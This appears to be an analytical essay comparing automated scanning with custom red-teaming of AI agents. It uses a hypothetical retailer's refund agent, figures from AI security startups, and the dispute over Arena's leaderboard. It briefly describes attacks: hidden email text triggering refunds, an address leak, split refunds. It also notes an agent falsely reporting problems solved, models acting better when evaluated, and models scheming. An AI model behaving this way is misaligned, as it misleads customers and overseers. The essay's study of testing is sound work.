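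Outside experts would then grade the findings without knowing which team had produced them, and count the distinct serious failures. The overlap between the teams would give a rough estimate of how many failures both had missed. If the automated team found 30 failures, the manual team found 20, and ten appeared on both lists, a method that biologists use to count wild animals would put the total at 60 (30 times 20, divided by 10), of which the teams would have found 40. The method assumes that each failure is equally easy to find, so it would underestimate the total if some were hard for everyone. The organizers should therefore also record the failures that users discover in the six months after release.

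The trial would need to cover at least two risks, one that a computer can check, such as data theft, and one that takes expert judgement, such as help for a novice in biology. If the automated team matched the mixed team on both, a testing firm could replace most of its testers without making its tests less thorough. If it matched the mixed team only on data theft, a firm that replaced its biologists to improve its margin would sell a worse test.

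## Whether standardized testing is shallower

A firm that sells the same test to thousands of customers can't design it around any one of them, so each run will probably be shallower than a good custom test. But software can repeat the test after every update, while few companies can afford a team of specialists more than once a year. Security companies have sold both kinds of test for decades as part of penetration testing, in which a client authorizes outsiders to try to break into its computers.

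### One customer-service agent, two kinds of test

A hypothetical furniture retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds of up to $300. The retailer updates the agent every two weeks. It could subscribe to the invented platform from the first section for $40,000 a year, or hire the invented testing firm for a $200,000 engagement.

| Part of depth | Platform scan | Custom engagement |
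|---|---|---|
| Access | Sends the agent emails and records what it does | Testers also read its instructions, logs and refund rules, and talk to staff |
| Skilled time | A few hours to set up the tests and read the results | 24 tester-weeks |
| Fit to the risk | Known attacks, adapted to the shop's products | Attacks based on how this shop handles money and complaints |
| Search for unknown failures | Flags only what its graders recognize | Testers can investigate anything odd |
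| Follow-up | Repeats before every update | One retest, then nothing until the next contract |

The scan would soon detect that hidden text in an email can trigger a refund, or that the agent gives a customer's address to anyone who claims to be her husband. These are familiar tricks, and software can try thousands of versions of each.

A standardized test would probably miss a customer who splits a $900 claim into three $300 refunds, because each refund is within the limit. A tester who had read the refund rules might try this on the first day. She might also notice that the agent tells customers their problem is solved when it isn't, perhaps because the retailer judges it by how many complaints it closes. A grader that looks for leaked data would not flag that reply. Once someone has thought of the split refund, though, the retailer can add it to the platform in a few minutes and test for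 it before every update.

The engagement's main weakness is that it happens only once a year. Suppose the agent acquires five faults a year, on random dates. The platform detects and blocks four before release but misses the fifth, which the retailer discovers in its accounts two years later. The testers find every fault present when they visit, and the retailer fixes them at once.

| Invented figures: weeks that customers are exposed to a year's faults | Four familiar faults | One strange fault | Total |
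|---|---|---|---|
| One engagement a year | 104 | 26 | 130 |
| A scan before every update | 0 | 104 | 104 |
| Both | 0 | 26 | 26 |

If all the faults do equal damage, the scan alone works better than the engagement alone and costs a fifth as much. Adding the engagement to the scan removes the strange fault 78 weeks sooner, so it repays its $200,000 only if that fault costs the retailer more than about $2,560 a week. Many shops could sensibly buy only the scan. This calculation doesn't help with a fault that could do irreversible harm the first time someone exploits it, because the average length of exposure hardly matters.

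### How penetration testing became a product

Penetration testing began as consulting, with experts attacking a client's network for days or weeks and writing a report. Scanners such as Nessus, released in 1998, automated the search for known weaknesses like outdated software. Bug bounties, which Netscape was offering for its browser in 1995, let companies pay independent hackers only for the flaws they reported. Security companies later sold scanning and monitoring by subscription.

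The newer methods have not replaced the older ones. In *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire, raises $40 million*, Goldman (2026) describes companies that still rely on a mix of outside penetration tests, bounties and internal red teams. The payment card industry's security standard generally requires a scan every three months and a penetration test at least once a year.

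A traditional test used to cost about $30,000 and take two weeks, according to *Why Lightspeed and Wiz's Assaf Rappaport bet $37 million on an AI-powered cyberattacker* (Lazarus, 2026). If two testers did the work at the invented firm's wages, they would cost $18,000 and leave a gross margin of 40%, close to the 38.4% that NCC Group's security business reported.

Rapid7, a listed security company, sells both software subscriptions and professional services. In 2025 its gross margin was 72% on subscriptions and only 12% on services (Rapid7, 2026). The services figure includes other work besides penetration testing, which Rapid7 does not report separately. The services margin had been 27% a year earlier, and it fell because services revenue dropped 19%, to $28.5 million, while the cost of providing those services dropped only 2%. In one quarter early in 2026, Rapid7 took in $5.64 million from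 services and spent $5.60 million delivering them, leaving almost no margin.

The hypothetical testing firm had the same problem when it lost a client. Rapid7 can absorb such a loss because services bring in only about 3% of its revenue. A firm that sold only services would have to cut staff or find other work quickly.

But customers don't seem to have moved their money from Rapid7's services to its software. Rapid7's annual recurring revenue fell from $840 million at the end of 2025 to $824 million by the middle of 2026. Some customers may have gone to competitors or done more of the work themselves.

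### What scanners miss

*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) compared three ways to find security flaws in six web applications written with AI. Static scanners read the source code, dynamic scanners attacked the running application, and people tested by hand. Of the 75 confirmed flaws, static scanners alone found 28, dynamic scanners alone found 24, and people alone found 11. More than one method found the other 12.

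Testers confirmed the most serious flaw by hand. One application's code contained the secret key used to sign login tokens, so an attacker with the key could forge a token for any user and take over the account. No scanner had shown that this flaw was exploitable. A company that relied on scanners would have missed it, even though it would have found 64 of the 75 flaws (85%).

A company that relied on manual testing would have found far fewer of the 75, because manual testing contributed to only 16. The study is small, and testers with more time might have found more, but reading every line of code by hand is a poor use of a skilled tester's time.

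Buying a second scanner can also help. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), a case study of one Java application, reported that different tools of the same type found different flaws. A 2009 comparison had the same result. A platform that combines several tools may therefore test more deeply than any one of them without more human labour.

### Hackers that work all night

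Several start-ups now sell AI agents that do much more than check a system against a list of known flaws. RunSybil's agent explores a running application, combines small weaknesses into a larger attack, and documents its findings without human help. Armadin, founded by the security entrepreneur Kevin Mandia, plans to run a swarm of attacking agents around the clock. It has raised $189.9 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Kevin Mandia's Armadin Launches With $190 Million in Funding*. In March 2026, RunSybil raised $40 million, and XBOW, a competitor, raised $120 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Another company, called A, had raised $37 million by June.

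These companies move skilled labour from testing each customer to building the attacker. Armadin employs specialist red-teamers alongside AI engineers, and RunSybil's co-founder Vlad Ionescu, who used to lead red teams at Meta, says the product gives customers skills that are very hard to hire. If he is right, a small company that could not afford Ionescu's time can buy some of his expertise, and its tests would become deeper even though it receives the same product as everyone else.

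So far the evidence for this comes mostly from the sellers. Ionescu told Goldman that customers had found critical flaws that traditional methods had missed. In an early trial, A found 1.2 million sensitive customer records that an unnamed company had left exposed for seven years. This doesn't show that a human tester would have missed the records, because the company may never have asked one to look there. Neither start-up has published a list of what its agents missed.

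*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) is a more independent comparison, although four of the researchers have ties to Gray Swan. Ten professionals and several AI agents tested the same university network of about 8,000 computers. The agents were good at searching systematically and pursuing several attacks at once, but they raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces.

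Some versions of the researchers' own agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Running an agent continuously at that rate would cost about $158,000 a year, more than five traditional tests. Running it for eight hours after each of the retailer's 26 updates would cost only about $3,700. The large saving therefore comes from testing what has changed, and continuous testing is worth its cost only if the agent keeps finding new problems.

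Guru Chahal, a partner at the venture firm Lightspeed, which invested in A, told Lazarus that a manual test every six to 12 months is now almost pointless because attackers can exploit a new flaw within minutes. Although he has a financial interest in that opinion, the retailer's numbers support part of it. A yearly test leaves familiar faults in place for six months on average, but that doesn't mean people should stop looking for unfamiliar ones.

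Customers also buy tests to satisfy auditors. RunSybil's chief executive, Ari Herbert-Voss, told Goldman that his product meets every requirement of regulators and compliance teams, but he considers the real work to be changing how customers fix flaws. A buyer who mainly wants the certificate has little reason to pay for a deeper test, whether software or a person does it. Compliance rules can therefore create a large market for shallow testing even where no venture capital is involved.

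### Scanners for AI systems

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compared four leading free tools for scanning AI models and found that they could misjudge whether an attack had succeeded in as many as 37% of cases. Repeating a scan helps if such mistakes are random. If the retailer's scanner misses a real failure 37% of the time, five independent runs would all miss it less than 1% of the time. But a grader that can't correctly assess a type of answer will probably misjudge it in every run, so the retailer will get 26 clean reports a year despite the failure.

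The 37% figure is old, and the developers have updated the tools many times since. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists 16 products, ten of them open source. It advises buyers to check whether a tool can attack their own application, hold a conversation over several turns, and hide instructions in documents or web pages that an agent will read. The retailer would need all three. The list compares features as the developers describe them and includes no laboratory results, so it can't show whether the grading has improved.

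Enkrypt AI is the only one of the six commercial platforms on the list that publishes its prices. Its standard paid plans cost $149 or $1,499 a month, or about $1,800 and $18,000 a year. A year of the cheaper plan costs 6% as much as one traditional penetration test, and a year of the more expensive plan costs 60% as much. Many customers at those prices would realistically have no test otherwise, and a shallow scan is clearly better than none.

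### Arena and its unpaid voters

Arena, formerly LMArena, has standardized human judgement instead of replacing it. (Gray Swan's red-teaming contests, also called Arena, are unrelated.) A visitor to its website types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a public ranking of models and sells more detailed evaluations to AI labs and other companies. In January 2026 LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reported 50 million votes, most of them apparently from the previous few months.

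Arena does not pay its voters. If each vote took 30 seconds and Arena had paid $21 an hour, the rate that some Mercor contractors reported, 50 million votes would have cost almost $9 million. Expert-data companies have to pay for every hour of work, so Arena can sell human judgement with far lower labour costs than they can.

The business has grown very fast. Its valuation tripled in the seven months to January, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Annualized revenue was then $30 million. By June it had reached $100 million, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). The company still said only that its annualized revenue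 was more than $100 million, so it is unclear how much revenue had grown since June.

Investors paid up to 31 times annualized revenue for Arena, compared with 6.7 times for Mercor a month later. Part of the difference is accounting, because Mercor's revenue includes contractors' pay. But investors still paid only about 20 times Mercor's gross profit. The remaining gap is consistent with investors paying extra for evaluation that needs little paid labour, although Arena hasn't published a gross margin and the two companies differ in many other ways.

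Arena's votes are good evidence of which answers people like. They are much less useful for finding dangerous behaviour, because most visitors can't tell whether a chemistry answer is correct, and none can see the model's reasoning or training. With its October funding, Arena released an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use. The index could reveal problems that ordinary users notice, but it would be less likely to catch a model that hides what it is doing.

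#### The dispute over the leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models and argued that Arena's ranking favoured large companies. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model in the month before it released Llama 4, and that companies could choose which result to publish. If a company submits 27 equally good versions, some will score higher by luck, and the best score will overstate the model's quality. The version of the paper presented at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, still included the finding of 27 private versions.

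LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Under the usual formula for such scores, an 11-point lead corresponds to winning about 51.6% of contests, compared with 50% for equally rated models. LMArena also says that any company may test several versions and that it published its policy in March 2024.

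New votes can correct for luck, but not for a difference between what voters like and what makes a model useful. If one of Meta's 27 versions was more flattering than the rest, voters might keep rewarding it for months. LMArena considers a lasting gain a real improvement, but Singh and colleagues worry that companies are learning to please Arena's voters without making better models.

In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% more than doubled its win rate on a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that the test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so it can't show how human voters would respond. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows how much a company can gain by training on material similar to the test.

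Another disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of Arena's data, and LMArena replies that open models account for 40.9% of its contests. The researchers count models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%. Their two categories total 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had submitted models to Arena and suspected that the site showed them too rarely. LMArena was defending its main asset. After the researchers found that 205 models had disappeared while the code listed only 47, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised to label some scores provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. It did not adopt the researchers' proposals to publish every private score and limit each company to about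 three versions at a time.

The criticism appeared in April 2025, a month before Arena announced its first large funding round and five months before it launched a paid product, so a popular test can evidently be gamed without venture money. But Arena now earns part of its income from the labs it ranks, which gives it a stronger reason to let them keep bad results private.

### Where penetration testing is a poor guide

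A server with unchanged software has the same flaws next month, but the company that supplies the model behind the retailer's agent might replace that model at any time. The retailer could then have a different agent without having changed anything, which makes frequent scans even more valuable for AI than for ordinary software.

Other differences favour specialists. Network scanners draw on public catalogues of specific, confirmed flaws, while lists of AI risks, such as the top tens published by the security group OWASP, mostly describe broad categories. A tester can use these lists as a reminder to look for hidden instructions, but nobody has a catalogue of all the ways a model might help someone make a pathogen.

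Some models seem to notice when they are being evaluated and may behave better as a result, which a server can't do during a penetration test. Running a standard test every two weeks gives a model, or the people who train it, more chances to learn the test's patterns. Evaluators can change the wording automatically, but a model might still recognize a familiar type of situation.

Finally, a company whose network scanner misses a flaw may learn about it when someone breaks in. The break-in is expensive, but the company and the scanner's maker learn from it what to add. If a model quietly deceives its developers, they may get no such feedback. Penetration testing is therefore a fairly good guide to testing the retailer's agent, but a poor guide to testing models for scheming.

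### Testing the same system both ways

Lin and colleagues' study shows that researchers can have people and software test the same live system. A similar but longer comparison would settle most of this dispute. A company could run a platform scan before every update for a year and commission a custom engagement on one of the same versions, without showing either team the other's results.

The organizers could first plant 20 faults in a copy of the agent, ten from published lists and ten that depend on the company's own rules. The planted faults would show what each method misses, which is hard to learn from real faults because nobody has a complete list of them. For real faults, the organizers would record how serious each one was, how long customers were exposed to it, and whether a complaint revealed it first. If the scans caught most of the ten company-specific faults, the case for calling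 the scans shallow would be much weaker.

Firms that sell both services could publish useful figures sooner. For each engagement, they could run their own scanner on the same version of the system and report how many serious faults only people found. They could also report whether platform subscribers keep buying engagements. Subscribers who do are adding frequent scans to in-depth testing. If subscribers stop while people are still finding serious faults that the scanner misses, their testing has become shallower, though far more frequent.
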